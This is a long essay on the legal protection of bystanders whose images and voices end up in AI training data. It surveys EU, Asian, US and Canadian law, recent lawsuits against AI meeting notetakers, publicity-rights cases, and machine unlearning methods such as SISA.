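EU lawmakers are trying to settle whether companies may rely on legitimate interest for AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, subject to conditions.

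National governments at first rejected the article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, which the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, they agreed on a position that included their own article, 88 bis, which allows companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI companies often rely on this ground already, but that its legality was disputed. Without the unconditional right proposed by the Commission, bystanders would have only the ordinary right to object.

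The campaign group noyb, in *AI*, called the result "digital expropriation", and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that other critics see it as a blanket permission. Calling it a blanket permission seems to go too far, because the new article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which requires tests of necessity and balance. But a bystander would find it much harder to argue that legitimate interest was not meant to cover training an AI model.

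Another part of the governments' text favours bystanders. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that coded data would no longer count as personal for any company without the means to re-identify people. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the present definition.

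None of this is law at the end of 2026. In October the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely, and the Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. The Parliament, the governments and the Commission then have to agree on one text.

### Other legislatures

China, South Korea and Texas have rules that deal directly with vehicle footage or biometric data in AI training, but the rules differ considerably in what they allow.

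China's rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, are based on the premise that a car cannot get consent from the people around it. If a car records people for driving safety and the footage leaves the vehicle, the company must anonymise it by deleting images in which someone could be identified or by obscuring faces. The car may use a clear image of a pedestrian to brake for her, but the company may not send her unobscured face to its training servers without her consent. Bystanders don't have to request this protection. The rules also class outside footage showing faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must normally store in China, so the motive is partly national security.

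South Korea relies on notice and refusal. Since September 2023, Article 25-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act has separately regulated moving cameras, including those on cars, robots and drones and those that people wear. Among other grounds, a business may film people in public if it makes the filming obvious with a light, sound or sign and they do not say they refuse. The filming must also stay within reasonable bounds. Bystanders can therefore refuse at the moment of recording, a right Europeans have only in theory, but it is hard to see how a pedestrian could refuse a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Refusal is more practical with a delivery robot or a person wearing camera glasses. The country's regulators have also let some developers of robots and self-driving vehicles train on unblurred footage under temporary exemptions with safeguards.

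Texas's biometric law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a face scan or voiceprint for a commercial purpose. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act amended that law, effective January 2026. Under one change, which seems intended to protect bystanders, a company can't treat a person as having consented merely because their picture is online, unless that person put it there. A picture posted by a friend therefore doesn't count as consent.

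Another change undoes most of this. The biometric law no longer applies to developing or training AI systems unless somebody uses the system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A company could compute face measurements from a stranger's photograph and use them to train a model that estimates age without violating this law. If the company later uses the same measurements for another commercial purpose, the ordinary rules and penalties apply, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

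The line Texas draws is defensible if the harm lies in identifying people, but it does not help someone whose complaint is that nobody asked for their consent.

### The man on the Otter call

In the United States, claims about recording are strongest when the recording is of speech. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter.ai account, sued the company in August 2025 after another participant's copy of its transcription software recorded a call he was on. The federal court in San Jose has combined his case with others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

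ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes allegations that Otter's assistant automatically joins Zoom, Teams and Google Meet calls, takes screenshots, makes voiceprints to recognise speakers in later meetings, and sends everything to Otter's servers, where the company uses it to train its speech recognition. Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get permission from their "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The policy also lets Otter keep data for as long as its purposes require. Those purposes include training AI, so the retention period has no obvious end.

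Whether any of this is unlawful depends first on whose consent the law requires. The federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one participant's consent, so the consent of the customer who switched on Otter would seem to be enough. Section 632 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967, prohibits recording a confidential communication unless everyone taking part consents. Section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication in transit without authority and using what was learned that way, so training on an intercepted conversation could itself be a violation. A victim can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to the National Law Review.

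The plaintiffs need an exception to the federal rule. One person's consent does not protect a recording made for the purpose of committing a crime or some other legal wrong. The wrong has to be separate from the recording, because otherwise the exception would make the rule meaningless. The plaintiffs argue that Otter's later use of the conversations is such a wrong. Companies in these cases usually answer that their purpose was to make money, not to injure anybody.

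### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper

Section 631 does not apply to the people taking part in a conversation, because nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation. Otter says it is merely a tool of the customer who invited it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two ways California courts deal with this argument. Some ask whether the company is an extension of the participant, like a tape recorder on the desk. Others apply the capability test, under which a company that is able to use the conversation for its own purposes counts as a third party and needs consent.

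In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2025, Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and a voice assistant made by ConverseNow took her name, address and credit card number. Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and let the case go ahead, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). At that stage, Taylor only had to allege that ConverseNow could use calls to improve its products, not prove that it had trained anything on hers.

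Critics of the capability test can fairly object that it covers almost every modern service, since any company that processes a call on its own servers could also use the call for something else. Under the extension test, a company could protect itself by promising to use the recordings only for its customer and keeping that promise. This would also give companies a good reason not to train on their customers' calls, which the capability test does not.

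The choice of test may not matter much in Otter's case, because the plaintiffs allege that Otter actually trains on the conversations. If so, it does more than record them as a tape recorder would, since it also uses them to improve its own product.

### What survived in August 2026

Judge Eumi K. Lee ruled on Otter's motion to dismiss on 13 August 2026. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* gives the fullest account of the outcome.

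| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Goes ahead |
| Wiretapping under CIPA | Goes ahead for the California plaintiffs |
| Voiceprints under Illinois's BIPA | Goes ahead |
| Unauthorised access to participants' computers | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs showed no loss of the kind these laws cover |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

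The wiretap claims depended on Otter's alleged practice of keeping conversations to develop its own models, which led the judge to find it plausible that Otter acts as an independent eavesdropper and not just as the host's assistant. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she also found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims.

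As judges do at this stage, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and asked whether they would add up to a violation, so Otter can still dispute what it did with the recordings. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by saying the court held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes it correctly.

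The judge ruled that calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" was not enough for a claim that depended on confidentiality, and wanted facts about what people had discussed. Future plaintiffs can include those facts in their complaints, but this is awkward for bystanders, who have to disclose something about a conversation to complain that a stranger heard it.

### Notice of recording, notice of training

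Otter's assistant usually appears in a meeting as an extra participant, so the company could argue that people who saw it and stayed agreed to be recorded. Later lawsuits concern products that other participants could not have seen. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against Granola, which captures sound directly from the user's computer without adding a participant to the meeting, and advertises this as an advantage. Granola offers ways to notify the other participants, but the user has to turn them on.

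Granola also trains on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans. The user can opt out, but the other people in the meeting can't, because the setting is in the user's account. Even for users who opt out, the company "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used before you changed the setting", according to a warning quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

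In a case against SoundHound, whose voice agent answers the phone for the restaurant chain Chipotle, the caller heard an announcement that the call would be recorded. She argues that it did not tell her that a separate AI company was listening and would keep her words to improve its models. If courts accept her argument, companies will need consent to training as well as to recording, and the usual announcement will not be enough. That seems right in principle, since people who agree to a recording usually assume it is for checking complaints.

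Having no account can be an advantage in court. A federal judge in California dismissed a Facebook user's claim that Meta's messaging services had captured his voiceprint, because he had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Brewer never agreed to any terms with Otter, so the company can't argue that he consented by signing up.

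Some courts have been less receptive. According to Inside Class Actions, a federal court in Illinois found no violation of the Wiretap Act in January 2026 in a case where an AI service had analysed a woman's call to her dentist's office, because the Act has an exception for equipment used in the ordinary course of business. In July a judge in Otter's district dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs had alleged what Gemini could read but not what it had read. An AI company's ability to use a conversation may make it an eavesdropper under California law, but Wen concludes from the Google ruling that this ability may not be enough to get a plaintiff into federal court.

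### Why a conversation is better protected than a face

The woman on the crossing and the man on the call both found that a company had recorded them without asking, but only the man has a good claim in an American court.

The usual explanation is that people choose who hears them speak but not who sees them in the street. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a glass phone booth without a warrant. Passersby could see him, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favor because he had closed the door to keep out the "uninvited ear," not to avoid being seen. Although the case was about the police, private law also draws this distinction. People speak on the assumption that they know who is listening, and would say different things if they knew they were wrong, whereas hardly anyone crosses a road differently because one more stranger may be looking.

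Wiretap laws protect what people say, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the company could identify the speaker. Claims over street pictures often fail because plaintiffs cannot show that the company could identify them. Anonymising the transcript afterwards does not undo the interception.

The explanation is less convincing for a camera fleet than for a passing stranger. Pedestrians also have some idea of who will see them, and they don't normally expect a company that keeps every frame. California's rule at least depends on what people expect, not on the technology. Section 632 does not protect a conversation that the speakers could expect others to overhear, so a newspaper seller has no claim under it for what he shouts across the pavement, though he may have one for what he tells a customer in a low voice.

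Smart glasses can record both sound and images. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* covers a suit in which a wearer alleges that his Meta glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not spoken the words that activate them. If he is right, the glasses also recorded the people he was talking to. In California, those people could sue over the recording of their half of the conversation, but they would have a much harder time suing over a picture the glasses took of their faces at the same time.

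## Publicity and image rights

If smart glasses photograph a person, the right of publicity is the one claim she has in American law that concerns her face and does not depend on a face scan. This right exists mostly in state law and lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. Celebrities bring most of the well-known cases, usually over advertisements, but in many states anyone can sue. Bystanders in training data rarely have a good case, because legislators and judges had in mind companies that show somebody to an audience, not companies that only train on a picture.

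### The four elements of a claim

California's courts ask whether the company used the plaintiff's identity to its advantage without consent, and whether this injured the plaintiff. A California court would ask these questions if the woman on the crossing sued a developer that trained an image generator on her picture.

A pedestrian whose picture was used in training can easily show that she did not consent. She can also show that the developer gained some advantage, since it collected street pictures to build something it sells. The developer will reply that it gained nothing from her in particular, because a picture of any other pedestrian would have worked as well.

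A bystander's publicity claim usually fails on the question of identity. A drinks company that puts a famous footballer on a billboard exploits his identity, and the advertisement would be worth much less with a stranger in his place. A developer that trains an image generator on a photograph of a woman crossing a road only wants an example of someone crossing a road. It doesn't know who she is, and her friends would not recognise her in the generator's pictures.

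The woman would also have trouble showing injury. Unlike the footballer, she has not lost a fee, because nobody pays to use her face, and a picture that stays on a company's server has not embarrassed her. California's publicity statute guarantees $750 to a successful plaintiff who cannot prove a larger loss, but it would not help her. It protects only people who are readily identifiable in a photograph and excludes those who appear merely as part of a group, which the statute says can be a crowd in a street.

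New York's law, as written, looks better for her. The state has no court-made right of privacy, only a statute. Under that statute, according to the federal court ruling in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a plaintiff must show that somebody used her name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. The ruling does not list injury as a requirement. Read literally, the statute seems to cover a company that copies a New Yorker's picture into the training set of a commercial product.

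Courts would probably not read the statute so literally. They interpret it narrowly to avoid restricting speech, and New York's highest court has held that it protects a person's identity, so a claim depends on how much identifying detail the picture shows. A picture that nobody outside the company sees shows very little. Still, the question seems open, and an appeals court described the publicity claims against Clearview AI, a face-search company, as "novel and untested".

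### Incidental use

Even when a company shows someone to the public, the incidental-use doctrine may defeat that person's claim if the appearance is too slight. Courts ask whether the person's name or face adds value to what the company is selling. A pedestrian who walks through the back of a film scene for two seconds usually cannot sue, even if her friends recognise her, because her appearance does not help sell the film.

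Under a related New York rule, a secondary commercial use of a picture is not unlawful if the main use is newsworthy, so a newspaper can use its own news pictures to sell subscriptions. New York's courts can also be lenient about how well a picture fits the story it illustrates. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes a man, not of Irish descent, who wore characteristically Irish clothes to watch New York's St Patrick's Day parade and appeared on a magazine cover a year later. The state's highest court ruled for the magazine.

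A developer might invoke the incidental-use doctrine, since one picture among millions contributes very little to a model. The doctrine is an awkward fit because courts developed it for works that an audience sees. Pictures of pedestrians are also far from incidental as a group, since a generator trained without them could not draw a street with people in it. But courts apply the doctrine to each plaintiff separately, which favours the developer.

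### Nussenzweig v. diCorcia

The New York case closest to a bystander's involved a portrait that an artist took without the subject's knowledge. Between 1999 and 2001, the photographer Philip-Lorca diCorcia used special lighting to photograph people walking through Times Square, and he chose 17 of the pictures for a series called *Heads*. One showed Erno Nussenzweig, an Orthodox Hasidic Jew who believed that this use of his image broke the commandment against graven images. The Pace/MacGill gallery exhibited the series in autumn 2001 and sold ten prints of his portrait, priced at $20,000 to $30,000 each. The 1709 Blog (2015) puts diCorcia's takings from a limited edition at about $240,000.

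Nussenzweig learned of the picture in March 2005 and sued. The defendants conceded that he had not consented, and the picture was clearly of him, so the dispute was over whether they had used it for advertising or trade. In *Nussenzweig v DiCorcia*, Gische (2006) ruled that the portrait was art, that art is constitutionally protected speech, and that selling it for a profit does not turn it into trade. DiCorcia had used the pictures to advertise only the series itself.

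She also ruled that Nussenzweig had sued too late. According to Pigott's *Nussenzweig v diCorcia* (2007), the one-year time limit runs from the first publication, even if the person pictured doesn't know about it. The state's highest court decided the case on this point alone, so it never ruled on the exemption for art. A lower appeal court has since applied the exemption to an artist who secretly photographed people through their apartment windows (New York Appellate Digest, *Acclaimed Photographer's Surreptitious Taking of Photographs of Plaintiffs Through Apartment Windows*).

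New York courts do not always dismiss claims by strangers on the street at the outset. Rudell (2006), in *Art, News and Privacy Expectations on the Streets of New York*, compares Nussenzweig's case with one against the broadcaster HBO, which a court allowed to proceed in the same year. The exemption for art is not limited to the United States. Blocman (2004), in *Exception for Artistic Purposes*, reports that a Paris court sided with a photographer who had secretly photographed people in the metro for a book.

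An AI developer cannot easily use diCorcia's defence, because a training set is not a work of art, though somebody who makes art with a generator might be able to. The one-year time limit is a more serious obstacle for bystanders. Nussenzweig missed it even though his photograph had hung in a gallery and appeared in two magazines, and a person in a training set is much less likely to discover in time that their image was used.

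### Germany and the accessory exception

Many civil-law countries presume that people control their own image, whether or not it is used in advertising. In Germany, section 22 of the *Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie*, in force since 1907, prohibits distributing or publicly displaying a person's portrait without that person's consent. Breaking the rule can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though prosecutors act only on a complaint.

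Section 23 lists exceptions, one of which covers most bystanders. No consent is necessary for pictures in which people appear only as accessories (*Beiwerk*) to a landscape or other place. German courts ask roughly whether the picture would keep its subject and character without the person. A mapping car's picture of a junction clearly would, so the woman on the crossing is an accessory. The newspaper seller may be one too, although a picture framed around his stall would be closer to a portrait. The exceptions do not apply if publishing the picture would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown, as it could for somebody leaving a clinic.

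The German time limit is more favorable to claimants than New York's. A claim for damages expires three years after the most recent unlawful act, so the period restarts each time a publisher unlawfully distributes a portrait.

The statute also provides for destroying unlawful portraits and any equipment intended exclusively for reproducing them. Its examples are moulds, plates and stones. A general image generator would not qualify, because it has many other uses. A small add-on model trained only to draw one person is much more like a printing plate, and a court might treat it as one.

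### Aubry v. Vice-Versa

The best-known legal victory for a photographed passerby came in Quebec. In 1988 Gilbert Duclos photographed 17-year-old Pascale Aubry sitting on a step in front of a building in Montreal. An arts magazine published the picture without asking her and sold 722 copies. Aubry sued for $10,000. Her evidence of harm was a few lines of testimony that her friends and people at school had laughed at her. The trial judge awarded her $2,000, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the award by five votes to two in *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa inc. et al* (1998).

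In *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada treated control of one's image as part of the right to privacy in Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. It held that a publisher is at fault as soon as it publishes a recognisable person's picture without consent, even if the picture does not harm the person's reputation. In New York, by contrast, the plaintiff in *Nussenzweig v. diCorcia* lost even though he was recognisable and had not consented.

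However, the same judgment gives bystanders little of this protection. As quoted in *A picture is worth a thousand words*, it says that a person who appears incidentally in a picture of a public place can be "an anonymous element of the scenery", and she then cannot complain even if she is technically identifiable. A member of a group who is not the picture's main subject cannot complain either. Aubry won because she was the subject. In a student essay comparing the case with Nussenzweig's, Hoang asks when a person is far enough into the background to be incidental. Under the judgment, that depends on the facts of each picture.

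Quebec's courts have been fairly willing to accept that people can be recognised even when their faces are hidden. In 2014 one awarded C$7,000 to a couple whom a newspaper editor had photographed at a flea market. The woman's niqab covered her face, but the judge agreed with her that people could recognise her from her husband beside her. In the same year a court made Google pay C$2,250 to the Montreal woman whom Street View had shown with her face blurred, according to The Irish Times' *Google fined for Street View images of woman's cleavage*. Both defendants had published their pictures, however.

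### Copying that nobody sees

None of these laws clearly covers a company that copies a picture, trains on it and never shows it to anyone. The German rule covers distributing and displaying pictures, and such a company does neither. A company that sold its pictures or passed them to another firm, as Uber does with its road video, would be distributing them. The accessory exception would cover most of the pedestrians in such footage, but perhaps not all. Training sets often contain figures that software has cut out of the street around them, and a woman alone in a frame is no longer an accessory to the street scene. This argument seems to be untested.

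The wording of Quebec's Civil Code is more favorable to bystanders. Article 36 treats using someone's image for any purpose other than the legitimate information of the public as an invasion of privacy, and training a photo editor does not inform the public. A company could probably defeat such a claim by arguing that the Supreme Court of Canada tied fault to publication, and that a person who cannot complain about appearing in the background of a published photograph has little ground to complain about one that stayed on a server.

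Hungary goes further than either. According to the encyclopedia article *Street photography*, its civil code has required permission since March 2014 to take a person's picture, not only to publish it, except for pictures of crowds. A Hungarian pedestrian photographed alone without permission would therefore have a claim before any training began, but the claim would be about the photograph, and training a model on it would not strengthen the claim.

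Europeans who object to the copying itself do better with data protection law, which covers storing a picture as well as showing it.

### Cloned voices

The case of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage shows how publicity law deals with a trained model, although they are New York voice actors rather than bystanders. In 2020 an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, a website for freelance work, paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for research. Another buyer had paid Sage $400 for what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. According to their complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voices. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers copies of their voices, his as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

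On 10 July 2025 Judge Oetken allowed their claims under New York's publicity statute to proceed. Lovo had argued that the statute didn't cover clones of living people, because the legislature had passed a separate provision in 2021 on digital replicas of the dead. He replied that New York's courts already treated recognisable computer-made likenesses of living people as covered, so the statute needed no amendment to cover them. He saw no reason to treat voices differently. Giving the clones invented names did not defeat the claims. Because the ruling came before any trial, Lovo can still dispute the facts.

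The judge also weakened the time limit that had barred Nussenzweig's claim. Lovo first published the voices more than a year before the lawsuit, but a new publication restarts the time limit, and a voice generator keeps producing new recordings. The judge therefore thought the actors might be able to show that they had sued in time. If other courts agree, a person whose face or voice a model can reproduce will have much longer to sue than somebody in a printed photograph.

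All of this concerned the clones. The actors challenged the training only under copyright law, and Oetken dismissed that claim because they had never explained what training is or how it works, though he allowed them to try again. He rejected the copyright claims over the clones outright because copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself.

The lawsuit's proposed class also includes people whose voices Lovo only used to create or refine its generator. Lovo has advertised that it used thousands of voices. Most of those speakers would struggle with the publicity claim if nobody can hear them in the generator's output. The man whose voice made up much of a small fine-tuning collection is better placed. Unlike the actors, he has no contract to rely on, but the statute doesn't require one, so he could sue if a company sold or advertised a voice that people recognised as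 his.

### Laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic, computer-made imitation of a particular person's face or voice. Legislators have been writing laws about these replicas since AI generators became good enough to replace performers.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, section 50-f | In force since 2021 | Replicas of dead performers |
| New York, advertising disclosure | Signed in December 2025, with effect from June 2026 | Advertisements with AI-made performers who are not recognisable as anyone real |
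| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to produce it |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Government proposal of June 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Sharing realistic imitations of a person with the public |
| United States, NO FAKES bill | Reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 | Unauthorised replicas, and tools designed mainly to make replicas of specific people |

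None of these measures regulates training as such. They apply when somebody publishes a replica or uses one commercially, and they generally leave developers free to train on anyone's face. The Tennessee law and the NO FAKES bill come closest to regulating training, because they also cover suppliers of tools. A model fine-tuned to imitate one neighbour's voice could well be such a tool, but a general image generator would not be, even if it occasionally reproduces a real person.

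Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the German parliament's research service, explain. This informs the audience but gives the person in the deepfake no right to block it.

Bystanders would gain some protection from the Danish proposal and the NO FAKES bill, which cover everyone and not only performers. New York's disclosure rule is the only one in the table that deals with invented people, whom a generator assembles from pictures of thousands of strangers. It requires a label on the advertisement but gives nothing to the people in those pictures.

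### Two bystanders in one generator

Suppose a travel writer photographs a newspaper seller at his stall, and hundreds of websites copy the portrait with the same caption. A developer trains an image generator on pictures from the web, including those copies, and on street footage that shows a woman on a crossing. The generator memorises the portrait, so anyone who enters a prompt similar to the caption gets the newspaper seller's face. It also learns what a crowd looks like from images of the woman and millions of other people.

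| | The newspaper seller | The woman on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Who would recognise them in the output? | Anyone who knows him | Nobody |
| New York | Possible claim if the use is for advertising or trade | Only the untested argument that training is itself a use |
| Germany | Possible claim, since he is the subject of the picture | None, since nobody distributes or displays her picture |
| Quebec | Possible claim if somebody publishes the output | Very weak |
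| Replica laws | Possible claim, mainly against whoever publishes the picture | None |

His case is good but not certain. Lovo chose to sell Lehrman's voice, whereas this developer never meant to offer the newspaper seller's face and would call its appearance an accident. He may have a stronger claim against a customer who puts the picture in an advertisement. If the customer prints it in an art book, New York's exemption for art may protect the customer. The newspaper seller would then be left with his claim against the developer, which depends on whether producing his portrait for paying users counts as using it for trade.

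The woman could make the same effort and fail, although the developer copied both of their pictures without asking and trained on them in the same way. The difference is that the portrait was copied often enough for the model to memorise it, and neither of them had any say in that.

If the developer adds a filter that stops the generator from showing the newspaper seller's face, it has probably done what these laws require from then on, even though the weights still hold the portrait.

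## Removing one person from a trained model

A filter may be enough if the newspaper seller only wants strangers to stop getting his portrait, but to get the portrait out of the model he has to ask for deletion. In Europe he would rely on Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure (also called the right to be forgotten). It lets people make a company delete their personal data on certain grounds, for instance because the company no longer needs the data, had no right to use them, or has lost a dispute over the person's objection to their use. The right has exceptions, such as for legal duties and some kinds of research.

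### What a deletion request can reach

A company may hold a bystander's data in its stored footage, in its training set and in the weights of its model.

Article 17 of the GDPR covers the footage, which is the original recording with its place and time, as long as somebody could reasonably identify the person in it. Under Article 19, the company must also tell everyone it gave the data to about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In Europe, this should at least require Uber to tell the partners that hold its road video about a deletion.

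The training set is usually a second copy of the footage, which software may have cropped, shrunk, blurred and labelled. Deleting the original footage does not delete this copy, and deleting the copy only affects models the company trains afterwards.

Machine learning researchers often assume that Article 17 also covers a model's weights, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is still up for debate. A request from the woman on the crossing would probably cover only the training set, because a large model keeps nothing that would identify her. The newspaper seller can argue that a generator that reproduces his portrait holds his personal data, though Hamburg's regulator rejected that argument for language models.

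### Exact unlearning

Nobody can delete the woman from a trained model, because no particular weights correspond to her. So machine unlearning aims to produce the kind of model the company would have had if it had never trained on her picture.

The comparison has to allow for chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares probabilities, as in this version from Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*:

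A(D without x) =ᵈ R(D, A(D), x)

D is the training set and x is the woman's picture. A is the training procedure, and A(D) is the model trained on all of D. R is the unlearning procedure, which takes the data, the trained model and the picture, and returns a new model. =ᵈ means that both sides produce any given model with the same probability. If the equation holds, nobody can tell from the new model whether the company trained on her picture and then removed it or never trained on it.

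Retraining from scratch without the picture always meets this definition, but it is extremely expensive for the largest models, and deletion laws set short deadlines. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a request, or 90 with an extension. A company can save money by handling many requests in one retraining run, but it may still have to retrain the same model many times.

### Approximate unlearning

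A cheaper goal is a model that is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined this with two conditions:

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ

Pr means probability, and S can be any set of possible models. For example, S could be all the models with an unusually low loss on the woman's picture, which is the sign used in a membership test. ε (unrelated to the noise in the loss formula for image generators) limits how much more likely one kind of model is to fall into S than the other, and e is about 2.718. δ is a very small probability by which this limit may be exceeded. If both ε and δ are zero, the unlearning is exact.

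Suppose a model retrained without the woman's picture would look suspicious on this test 2% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the unlearned model can look suspicious at most 2.2% of the time, plus δ. With ε = 3, the limit is about 40%. With ε = 4, it is above 100%, so it has no effect on this test.

The second condition guards against excessive unlearning. If the unlearned model does far worse on her picture than a model retrained without it would, this also reveals that the company once had the picture.

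Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model with one weight for each training example, which is zero if the example was absent. Shrinking that weight to nearly zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't exactly zero knows the example was there. Their method therefore adds random noise during training to hide such remnants.

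If a model were trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect it, the developer could meet a removal request under this definition by doing nothing. Guo and colleagues note, however, that most models trained this way are much less accurate. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, object that each person's influence would still be above zero, while forgetting requires it to be exactly zero. A tiny influence does no harm to a bystander who worries that somebody could detect or extract her picture, but one who objects to helping build the model at all would need it to be zero.

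### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, that gives exact unlearning without retraining everything:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts called shards, for example 20, so that each picture is in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange anything.
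3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To label a new picture, all 20 models give an answer, and the majority wins.

To remove the woman's frame, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model from the weights saved just before the frame's slice was added. The other 19 models never trained on her frame, so they can stay as they are.

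With 20 shards, removing one frame means retraining on 5% of the data. If the developer uses 50 slices, starting from saved weights cuts the work by about a third on average, to roughly 3.4% of a full retraining.

The saving shrinks quickly when there are more frames. Consider a commuter who appears in 50 frames scattered at random. Each frame misses a given shard with a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. All 50 miss it with a probability of 0.95^50, which is about 0.077. So a shard has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them, and the expected number of affected shards is

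20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5

| Frames to remove together | Shards affected, on average | Data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

The table is the same for 50 people with one frame each, so a company that batches requests also loses most of the benefit. Handling the 50 frames one at a time would be worse, adding up to two and a half full retrainings. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears above about three requests per shard, which is 60 requests here.

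They suggest grouping data that people are likely to want deleted. If a developer puts all the commuter's frames in one shard, it has to retrain on only 5% of the data. But a model trained on a shard from a single district would work poorly on other districts' streets. A street-camera company could avoid this by keeping each corner's pictures together and assigning the corners to shards at random, so that every shard covers the whole city. The commuter would then affect one shard, or two if cameras also pass his office. Keeping each corner's pictures together would also prevent a near-identical frame, taken a second later, from staying behind in another shard.

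Grouping people is riskier than grouping places. Bourtoule and colleagues expect that people whom a system treats unfairly may be more likely to ask for deletion, and warn that grouping their data could make the system's predictions less fair. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that researchers often test unlearning by removing random examples, although real requests depend on who people are and whom they know. In their image experiments, requests chosen to damage the model hurt it clearly more than random ones.

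The method can also reduce accuracy and may save little time. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues removed 18 pictures from a set of house-number images about 2.5 times faster than by full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 39 pictures was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the method cannot then remove anyone who appears in those pictures.

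A vote works well for models that choose a label, but it is unclear how 20 image generators would vote on a picture. The developer also has to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add this kind of structure to an existing model.

The guarantee holds only if deletion requests do not depend on models that the company released after earlier removals, according to research that Cianfarani and Cohen describe. They give the example of Alice, who decides against deletion when a chatbot comes out but changes her mind weeks later because an updated version has begun to repeat her personal information. Bystanders are likely to behave like Alice, since most would learn they were in the data only from something the model did. Researchers have since found ways to repair the guarantee with differential privacy.

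### Traces that cheaper methods leave

Most companies have one large model and no shards, so they would have to adjust its weights directly. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the person's pictures. Another continues ordinary training on everybody else's pictures and relies on the influence of the removed ones fading. A third estimates what the weights would have been without the person's pictures and changes them to those values in one step.

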